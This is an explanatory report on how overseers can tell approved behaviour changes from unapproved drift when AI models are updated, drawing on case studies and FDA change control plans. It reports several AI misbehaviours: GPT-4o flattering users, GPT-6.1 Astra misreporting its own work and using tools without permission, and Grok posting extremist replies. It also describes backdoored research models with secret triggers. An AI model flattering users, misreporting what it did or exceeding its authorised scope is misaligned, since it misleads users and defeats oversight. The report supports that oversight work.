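# Separating sanctioned behavior changes from drift when AI models are updated

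## What a model update changes, and when a change counts as sanctioned

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Developers revise and replace these models often. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists seven general-purpose language models that the company released between September 3 and November 17, 2026.

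Every release changes a model's behavior. The developer intends some of these changes, such as better code or shorter answers, but not others. Anyone whose job is to check the model is an overseer, such as a release board inside the company, a regulator, an outside auditor, or a customer with a product built on it. Overseers need to tell intended and unintended changes apart because an intended change needs checking against its purpose, while an unintended one needs an explanation first.

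### The layers of an update

What a user experiences as "the model" is several layers, and a developer can change any of them while leaving the others alone.

The weights are the deepest layer, billions of numbers that determine which token is likely to come next. A developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text and then adjusts it in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training on example responses written by people or other models, which makes similar responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and training shifts the weights toward the higher-rated ones. Each score is a reward signal, and OpenAI combines several, covering correctness, safety, whether users liked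 the answer, and agreement with its behavior specification, the standing document on how its models should behave. The result depends on how these signals are weighted, so adding one also reduces the influence of the others.

Rewarding a behavior under one prompt can also change a model's behavior under all others, because the same weights serve every conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers that mentioned the creatures higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it.

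The system prompt is text that the developer places before each conversation. Changing it takes minutes and no training. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added to the coding tool's system prompt in April 2026 that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no regressions in weeks of internal testing. After users complained, it ran a broader set of evaluations, saw a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the line four days after shipping it.

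A prompt change can still affect behavior much less than a change of weights. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested language models as peer reviewers, varying both the instructions and the model version. Told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and the later Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Changing the prompt or client software moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. The Opus comparison used only 24 papers, so the exact figures are rough, but the version change clearly had the larger effect.

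A model's behavior also depends on product decisions outside the prompt, such as which tools it can call, what it keeps in memory, and how long it reasons before answering. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. Later that month it shipped a change meant to discard old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug made the software discard it again at every later turn, and users found the assistant forgetful and repetitive, even though the model's weights had not changed.

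Serving software runs a model's weights on hardware. It rounds numbers, reuses earlier computation and applies its own default settings. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a rounding difference that changes one token can change the rest of the answer. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran identical weights and prompts through five serving engines and a reference implementation. On grade-school math problems, one small reasoning model's highest and lowest scores were 16.6 percentage points apart, and one engine's answers differed from the reference on 27% of the questions. That was the extreme case; another model's scores varied by less than half a point on the same problems. The reasoning model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safety training also varied by 8.9 points with the engine, so a safety test on one engine may not predict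 how the model behaves on another.

### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a fixed model version. An alias is a name the provider can point at a different version, so an application that calls the alias gets the new model without any change to its own code. The name gpt-5.6, for instance, routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol. OpenAI moved another alias, chat-latest, to newer versions on October 7 and November 24, 2026. (Confusingly, the changelog entries call chat-latest a snapshot.)

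The behavior users get through a single alias can change substantially. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed.

Snapshots only partly protect against this, because the provider can still change the software around the weights. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that between June and August, with the model version held fixed, one component of the bias halved while a related component did not change. A single overall score could have hidden the change.

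### Why comparing weights is unlike comparing code

Software engineers can see what an update changed by using a version-control system, which shows the old code beside the new so that a reviewer can read the lines that differ. Reviewers sometimes miss faults that are visible in the code. Anthropic's idle-session bug got past several human and automated code reviews, but Claude Opus 4.7 found it when Anthropic later gave the model the surrounding code.

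Weights can't be read in a comparable way. Subtracting the old weights from the new leaves billions of small numbers, and a single one rarely means anything by itself because the effect depends on how they combine on a particular input. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of variants of a model, each to bring up a particular topic only when a message began with a secret code. They then tried to recover the topic. Asking each variant what it had been trained on produced guesses that averaged 1.2 on a five-point scale of closeness to the truth, and putting 20 ordinary questions to it produced guesses that averaged 1.4. A purpose-built add-on that makes the altered model describe its own change averaged 4.8, but an add-on trained for one kind of change was essentially useless for another.

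In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) use an explicit analogy with version control to motivate model diffing. Model diffing is the search for differences between two models without deciding in advance what to look for.

An overseer who reads the training data instead may still not foresee how it will change the model's behavior. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) gave machine learning researchers small datasets and a list of eight behaviors, and asked which behavior training on each dataset would produce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets with surprising effects, so the effects of ordinary data are probably easier to predict. But they also cite an example from a production model,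 a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset made the model more dishonest, and this was discovered only after deployment.

So an overseer mostly has to learn what an update did by observing behavior, which makes it important to decide beforehand what to compare the observations with.

### What makes a change sanctioned

A sanctioned change is a behavioral difference that someone with authority approved in advance, within stated bounds. The definition contains four conditions.

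1. Someone entitled to approve the change approved it. An engineer who can merge code does not necessarily have authority over how the assistant treats a user in distress.
2. The approval came before release. Otherwise a developer could look at whatever came out of training and endorse it.
3. The approval was specific enough for someone else to check. "More helpful" rules nothing out, whereas "refuses fewer harmless medical questions" can turn out false.
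4. The change stayed within its bounds. Approval for answers 10 to 20% shorter does not cover answers 60% shorter.

A measurement makes the last two conditions precise. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) defines the change at an update as ΔB = B(new) − B(old), where B is a measured behavior. A behavioral shift has occurred when the size of ΔB exceeds a threshold ε, chosen to suit the measure and its use. The paper's example is a medical assistant that should tell people with urgent symptoms to get immediate help. It does so 85% of the time at first, 90% after one update, and 20% after the next. With ε at 10 points, only the second update produces a shift.

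For a change to count as sanctioned, ΔB must also fall within limits L and U that were written down beforehand, so that L ≤ ΔB ≤ U. The change control plans that the US Food and Drug Administration reviews for medical devices use a similar idea.

Drift is any behavioral difference between versions that nobody authorized, regardless of its cause or whether it does harm. A side effect is drift caused by an authorized change. The goblins were a side effect of the Nerdy reward, and the loss of coding quality was one of the word limits. Anthropic's idle-session bug was also drift, but "side effect" describes it poorly because the shipped software did not do what the reviewers had approved.

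Whether a change was sanctioned doesn't settle whether it is good, since an approver can make a mistake and an accident can be harmless or even welcome. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, keeps the two questions separate. Its basic statistic is the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes (answer, abstain, escalate) for the same request. A nonzero value is not in itself a failure, because the new outcome may be better, but someone should inspect the requests whose outcomes changed.

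| | Harmful | Harmless or beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanctioned** | Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, explained the change to users, and later judged it the wrong tradeoff | OpenAI fixed a bug on September 25, 2026 that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| **Not sanctioned (drift)** | An April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and impulses, as OpenAI acknowledged | Several GPT models mentioned goblins more and more often, a habit OpenAI traced to a personality reward |

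The top row depends on a generous reading. Anthropic expected from its tests that the model would be slightly less intelligent in exchange for much shorter waits, but its account gives no figure for how much loss it would accept. Any loss beyond that amount would be drift. OpenAI's notice of the image fix also gives no bounds, and only advises customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Public records seldom show that a real update meets all four conditions.

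"Drift" has other meanings in neighboring fields. Data drift is a change in the world while the model stays the same. For example, a fraud detector trained before a new payment method appeared gets worse once people start using it. Updating the model usually fixes data drift, whereas in this report the update is the possible cause of drift. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) uses "version drift" for a change in how a provider delivers the same model and "product drift" for the replacement or removal of the model behind a name. Those terms describe where a change happened, and either kind of change could be sanctioned.

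### Missing intentions and vanishing standards

Applying the four conditions requires a record of what the developer intended, and often there is none, at least in public. OpenAI conceded after the GPT-4o episode that its release notes had contained too little information about the changes. In its changelog entries for chat-latest in October and November 2026, it still announced a new version without saying how the model's behavior differed. If nobody wrote the intention down, an overseer who asks later has to rely on the recollections of people who may by then prefer to say the change was intended.

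The other difficulty is that re-baselining, or making the newest version the standard of comparison, can hide gradual drift. ΔB, as Ciaperoni and colleagues define it, compares each version with its immediate predecessor, so a behavior that loses 8 points at every update never crosses a 10-point threshold, however far it eventually falls.

The older version may also be unavailable. OpenAI first deprecates its models and then shuts them down, after which they no longer accept requests through the standard interface. Facchini audited four providers' models for bias in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. Two had been retired, and one was no longer available by the same route. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its pattern of bias was significantly different.

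### Who the overseers are and what they can see

A developer's release board has the most access. It can examine weights, training data, reward signals, prompts, serving logs, and old versions, and it can talk to the colleagues who made the decisions. But it is part of the company that wants to release the update, and even with this access it may not see what users get. Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not initially reproduce the Claude Code problems, and the company has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public build.

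What an outside auditor can examine depends on the access the developer grants. An auditor with the weights can study the model's internal workings, and one with training records can try to trace a behavior to its source. Many auditors can only send questions and read answers. They are testing the weights and serving software together, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) says of its own comparisons of model versions, so they cannot tell which of the two changed.

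A regulator can compel evidence but usually depends on others to produce it. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, and accepts the result for up to a year. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (the formal check that a system meets the law's requirements) when a modification alters a high-risk system's risk profile, but this requirement is of little use if nobody reports the modification.

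Customers see the least. They have only a model name, the responses, and any notice the provider chooses to give. Facchini found notice periods from zero to six months, in documentation that providers can edit at will. In the two cases that could be checked, the provider had missed its own deadline. Yet customers are often still answerable for decisions made with the model. They do have the model's earlier answers on their own work, if they kept them.

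## Updates that went wrong

Most of what the public knows about failed updates comes from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each has explained at least one failure in writing, usually in enough detail to work out what it meant to change, what else changed, which checks it ran, who noticed the problem and how long it lasted. The fullest explanation is of the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

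OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. For each one, staff usually tested many small training adjustments separately, then combined them and evaluated the resulting model. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the failure, the company wanted the April update to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective. The update also included better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

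One of the changes was a new reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The sycophancy included fueling users' anger and reinforcing their negative emotions, as well as flattery. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made this worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report retraining the model without each change in turn, which would have shown how much each contributed.

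Before launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions covering math, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. The small number of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it.

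The A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed because the test's metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that the update had added as a reward. Training a model to earn thumbs-up ratings tends to raise its score on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers improve. OpenAI says, more mildly, that the A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

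Internal experts who spend time talking to each new model, a practice OpenAI calls "vibe checks", came closest to catching the problem. Some of them said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style, and their testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The Model Spec, OpenAI's behavior specification, already discouraged sycophancy, but the release process did not include a test for it.

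OpenAI launched a model with good metrics even though a few testers had doubts they could not quantify. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt to soften the behavior. On Monday they began a rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable, so the old version was fully back about five days after the rollout began. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not proactively announced it, so users who found the new model strange had no description of the intended change to compare it with.

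In its full account on May 2, OpenAI promised several reforms:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and improve its tests of adherence to the Model Spec.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
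- It would announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

### The goblin habit, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

The GPT-4o failure was obvious within days. OpenAI's next well-documented side effect, its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins, also began with a reward signal but took months to explain.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, though no evaluation score had dropped. OpenAI looked into the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time.

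The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. They received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as other users. That led OpenAI to the reward meant for the Nerdy style.

The habit could also pass from one stage of training to another. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, so the model produced more of them. OpenAI then reused model-written answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the habit stronger. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and similar tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

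OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction there to suppress these mentions. OpenAI published its explanation on April 29, more than five months after the first measurement.

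The goblin habit hurt no one, but a harmful habit could spread through reused training data in the same way, and resetting the baseline at each release would help hide it.

### Whether OpenAI's reforms took hold

The best public evidence that OpenAI changed its process is its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that drew on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was less prone to laziness than earlier ones, but it sometimes misreported what it had and hadn't done. It would also continue with a task without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services even if that might be unsafe. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model scored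 worse than its predecessor on two evaluations that measured these behaviors.

This differs from April 2025, when OpenAI used its deception evaluations mostly to track progress and rarely held up a launch because of them. The regression also looks like a side effect. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorized scope and getting it to persist when a task becomes difficult, so an attempt to improve persistence could easily have made the model worse at staying within scope.

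The cancellation doesn't show whether OpenAI would now catch a problem like GPT-4o's, because Astra failed existing evaluations, while GPT-4o passed every evaluation OpenAI had for it. The only warning about GPT-4o came from testers' impressions. Neither press report describes OpenAI stopping a release on impressions alone, which is the harder promise to keep. OpenAI has done worse at keeping its promise to explain subtle updates, at least to developers, as the uninformative changelog entries for chat-latest show.

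### Grok, 2025

In May 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a failure that better evaluations would not have prevented. Its chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone edited Grok's system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and users noticed. The problem lasted a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

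xAI called the edit unauthorized and said it violated the company's policies and core values, according to the statement VentureBeat reproduces. IT-Online, citing the same statement, reports that whoever made the edit bypassed the existing review process for prompt changes. The model followed its instructions, and somebody clearly intended the change but lacked the authority to make it.

xAI had already blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. After the May incident, the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that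 automated systems missed. heise online pointed out that xAI did not explain how an unauthorized person had obtained such access or why nobody had noticed at first.

Less than two months later Grok failed again, this time because of a faulty update. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI changed code that prepares Grok's input, and the change reactivated a set of deprecated instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the explanation xAI posted that Friday.

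xAI says that it observed the responses on the morning of July 8 and began investigating at once. The update had been live for 16 hours by the time the company disabled the chatbot. To find the cause, engineers ran ablations, meaning that they removed parts of the instructions and checked whether the behavior changed. They traced the problem to a few lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Others told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Much of this reads like ordinary advice on style. But in a thread full of extremist posts, reflecting the tone means writing another extremist post, and xAI concluded that the instructions had led Grok to override its core values for the sake of engagement.

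The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. The explanation Engadget quotes doesn't mention any test the update passed before going live, so an outsider can't tell whether a check failed or there was none.

The July failure also exposed gaps in the May reforms. Round-the-clock monitoring should have caught the fault, which began at 11 p.m., before the next morning. A published prompt is useful to the public only if it contains everything the model receives. Readers of the published file may never see instructions that other code adds later.

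### Claude's serving faults, August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. In August 2025, three unrelated faults in the serving software made Claude's answers worse for some users. Anthropic describes each fault in McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

On August 5, a routing fault began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a much larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced load across servers made the misrouting much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated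 bad answers while others got none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The corruption fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. The software occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear, so users saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code.

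The token-selection fault had a longer history. Before choosing a token, the software narrows the options to the most probable ones, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find them. The chips also did some of the arithmetic at 16-bit precision and some at 32-bit, so different steps could rank different tokens as the most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. In December 2024 Anthropic had added a workaround for one form of this problem. In late August 2025 engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing that they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could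 work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a bad token may not change the final score. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which kept them from examining many of the failures. Anthropic also had no clear way to connect online complaints with recent infrastructure changes. When negative reports jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately link them to the load-balancing change.

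Anthropic took weeks to establish the extent of the problem. On September 9, it announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that two issues had been resolved, and thanked users whose detailed reports had helped isolate them. Three days later it added that one of the issues had also affected Claude Opus 3. The log dates the end of the routing fault to September 4, whereas McAllister dates the fix to September 4 and the end of its rollout to September 18.

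Anthropic switched to an exact method of selecting tokens, which is slightly less efficient, and added tests for unexpected characters. It also promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems serving real users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who thought this missed the point. He saw no sign of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known right answer, and objected that Anthropic planned to rely even more on evaluations of the whole model.

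Hearn is right that a test can check definitively whether a function returned the most probable token, whereas a benchmark score reflects this only indirectly. But this bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, so a simple unit test could easily have missed it. Anthropic probably needed both unit tests and benchmarks.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

About seven months later, Anthropic attributed another wave of complaints to three changes to Claude Code: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding old reasoning, and word limits in the system prompt. Users complained for six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The changes started on different dates and affected different users, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints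 from normal variation in feedback.

The reduction in reasoning effort lasted from March 4 to April 7. Anthropic had announced it in the product, and when users said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, the company first made the setting easier to find. Most users still kept the default, so they continued to get reduced reasoning effort even though they could have undone the change themselves.

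The bug that discarded old reasoning lasted from March 26 to April 10. Claude Code normally saves money by reusing stored prompts, but the bug kept deleting reasoning, so the stored copies no longer matched. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast, a complaint that seemed unrelated to memory.

Besides code review, the faulty change had passed unit tests, tests of the whole product, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions left idle, and two unrelated changes made it even harder to reproduce: an experiment that ran only inside Anthropic, and a new way of displaying the model's reasoning that suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

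The word limits lasted only from April 16 to April 20, but Anthropic says they hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, similar to how the GPT-4o update went wrong. It found the effect by removing lines from the prompt to measure what each one did.

Users again did much of the investigating. *Mystery solved* describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, examined 6,852 Claude Code session files and more than 234,000 tool calls. Anthropic said that people who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples had made the fixes possible.

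The company now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable will also go through a trial period and a gradual rollout.

It had also promised better evaluations in September 2025, yet its evaluations initially failed to reproduce the 2026 problems. It may still have kept its promise, because the earlier faults were in the software that serves the model, while the later ones were in the product built around it, which a test of the model alone would not cover. Similarly, xAI tightened its control over prompt edits in May 2025, and its July failure came from a code update. Both companies had strengthened the part of the system that had just failed, and the next problem appeared in a different part.

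### The cases sorted by cause

| Case | Type | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | Side effect | About 3 days to the first mitigation, 5 to full rollback | Early usage and user feedback, after some testers had voiced doubts |
| Goblin habit, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Side effect | Months, across several models | User complaints and a safety researcher |
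| Claude Code word limits, April 2026 | Side effect | 4 days | User complaints, then tests of individual prompt lines |
| Grok censoring sources, February 2025 | Unauthorized change | Brief | Not clear |
| Grok on "white genocide", May 2025 | Unauthorized change | A few hours | Users |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Technical fault | 16 hours | xAI says it observed the responses |
| Claude serving faults, August–September 2025 | Technical fault | About a month for the routing fault | User reports |
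| Claude Code's discarded reasoning, March–April 2026 | Technical fault | 15 days | User reports |

The table omits Claude Code's lower reasoning effort because Anthropic approved that change and later regretted it. The July Grok failure is harder to classify. It counts as a technical fault if xAI is right that the old instructions came back by accident, but someone at the company had presumably once written those instructions for use.

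Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because the companies don't publish how many changes they make to models, prompts and serving software. The list also can't be used to rank the companies. Anthropic appears often partly because it publishes detailed explanations, and a developer that published none would not appear.

The list also makes internal testing look worse than it is, because the public rarely hears about problems that developers catch before release. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception. This underreporting helps explain why users had a part in uncovering so many of the failures that did become public.

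Most of these failures were also easy to notice, such as Nazi slogans, stray Chinese characters and goblins. Users are much less likely to notice if a model becomes slightly worse at explaining a lease, or slightly more willing to agree with one side of an argument, because each user sees only a few answers and can rarely compare them with the old version's. Such drift could be common without any public record of it.

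## Declaring the intended changes before the update

An overseer can check an update against its purpose only if somebody recorded the purpose first. A change declaration is a record, written before the update, of what should change, by how much, and what must stay the same. Public records of chat model updates rarely contain one. Medical device makers have more practice writing them, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them change an authorized device without a new review if the agency has already reviewed their plan for the change.

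### How the FDA came to approve changes in advance

The maker of a medical device normally needs new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits machine learning badly, since a maker may want to retrain its software whenever enough new data arrives. In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed that the maker describe its future changes in the original application, so that the agency could review the device and the changes together. The document that describes the changes is called a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

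The FDA accepted predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for some time before any statute mentioned them, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). In December 2022, Congress gave them an explicit legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a maker doesn't have to file a new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The FDA may set performance requirements for these changes and require a notice if the device doesn't work as intended. The section also specifies which version of a device the makers of later products must use for comparison. FDA officials explained in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that the section covers every type of device and that using a plan is optional.

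The FDA's current guidance for AI-enabled devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025). The agency issued it on August 18, 2025, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). It follows a December 2024 edition with the same title (FDA, 2024). Both editions recommend providing a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. Unlike section 515C, these recommendations are not law.

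### What a plan contains

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it, and the performance the maker expects afterwards. Under the December 2024 edition, the changes should be limited in number, specific, and testable by the maker. A maker might plan to retrain on new data from the same kind of patient, accept images from another brand of scanner, or support a particular group of patients better. Every change must stay within the device's intended use. The description also covers how often updates will come, whether software or a person will apply them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

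The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out and test each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers where new data will come from, how the maker will establish the right answer for each case, and how it will keep test data away from training.
- Re-training covers which parts of the model may change and what sets off a new round of training, such as a certain quantity of new data.
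- Performance evaluation covers the measures, the statistical tests and the pass marks. The maker compares the new version with both the original device and the last modified one, and also tests specifications that the change might disturb by accident.
- Update procedures cover how the maker will install the update, tell users about it and monitor the device afterwards.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each modification individually, then examines how the modifications affect one another and their combined effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows why the combined effect matters, since each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

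A traceability table connects the planned changes to the protocol, with one row for each modification and one column for each of the four components. Each cell lists a method and where the application describes it. In the FDA's sample, three modifications share one update procedure, but each has its own performance evaluation. An empty cell shows that nobody has worked out how to test that change.

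The plan must also commit the maker to a rule for modifications that fail. If a modification misses its criteria and the maker cannot resolve the problem, the maker records the failure and does not implement the modification. The maker may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This makes sense if, for example, someone loaded the wrong data file, but it also gives the maker a reason to look harder for errors in the test after a bad result than after a good one. Because the failed test is on record, a reviewer can notice if the maker keeps doing this.

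A device that departs from its plan is generally legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek to have it seized or to stop its sale. The maker also cannot quietly widen the limits after seeing the results, because each plan has a version number and revising it generally requires a new submission.

### A lung diagnostic updated under its plan

Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, without an invasive procedure. The FDA authorized its plan along with the original device, and *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker later used it. (*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* uses older names for the plan's parts, "pre-specifications" for the permitted types of change and "algorithm change protocol" for the methods.)

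The maker retrained the model and divided its data so that no patient appeared in both the training set and the test set. The updated version then had to meet the maker's targets for the original device on sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software identifies, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software correctly clears. The maker also compared the new version with the previous one in subgroups of patients to confirm non-inferiority, meaning that any loss stayed within an agreed margin. The protocol required all of this before deployment, and the update needed no new submission to the FDA.

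The overall targets came from the original device, so a series of slightly worse versions could not gradually lower the pass mark. The subgroup comparison could catch an update that improved the average while getting worse for a group such as older patients.

### Few devices have plans

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found such plans for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share, 28 of 168 devices from 2024 (16.7%).

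The counts are hard to reconcile. The 2024 study found 15 plans for radiology devices in that year alone. But *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which searched records up to April 2026, found 34 in total. Of those, 22 were from 2025, which leaves at most 12 for all other years. The FDA's database and the individual device summaries disagreed for 9 of the 34 devices, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Even by the highest count, most AI devices have no plan.

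The public descriptions of these plans vary in detail. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 90% of the plans in Dabek's study listed their modifications and 83% gave a protocol. Only 72% included both of these as well as an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The radiology review gave public documentation an average score of 5 on an eight-point scale. None of the summaries stated how much data drift would trigger retraining.

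These studies examined only publicly available information. The full plans that the FDA reviewed may be much more specific, because makers can withhold trade secrets from the public. But an outside auditor or a hospital can't check an update against unpublished limits.

Dabek and colleagues say the barriers to wider use remain unidentified. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* suggests one barrier is that a plan covers only changes the maker can anticipate when applying. Makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate their changes, and this is likely to be even harder for makers of chat models.

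### The EU's rule on predetermined changes

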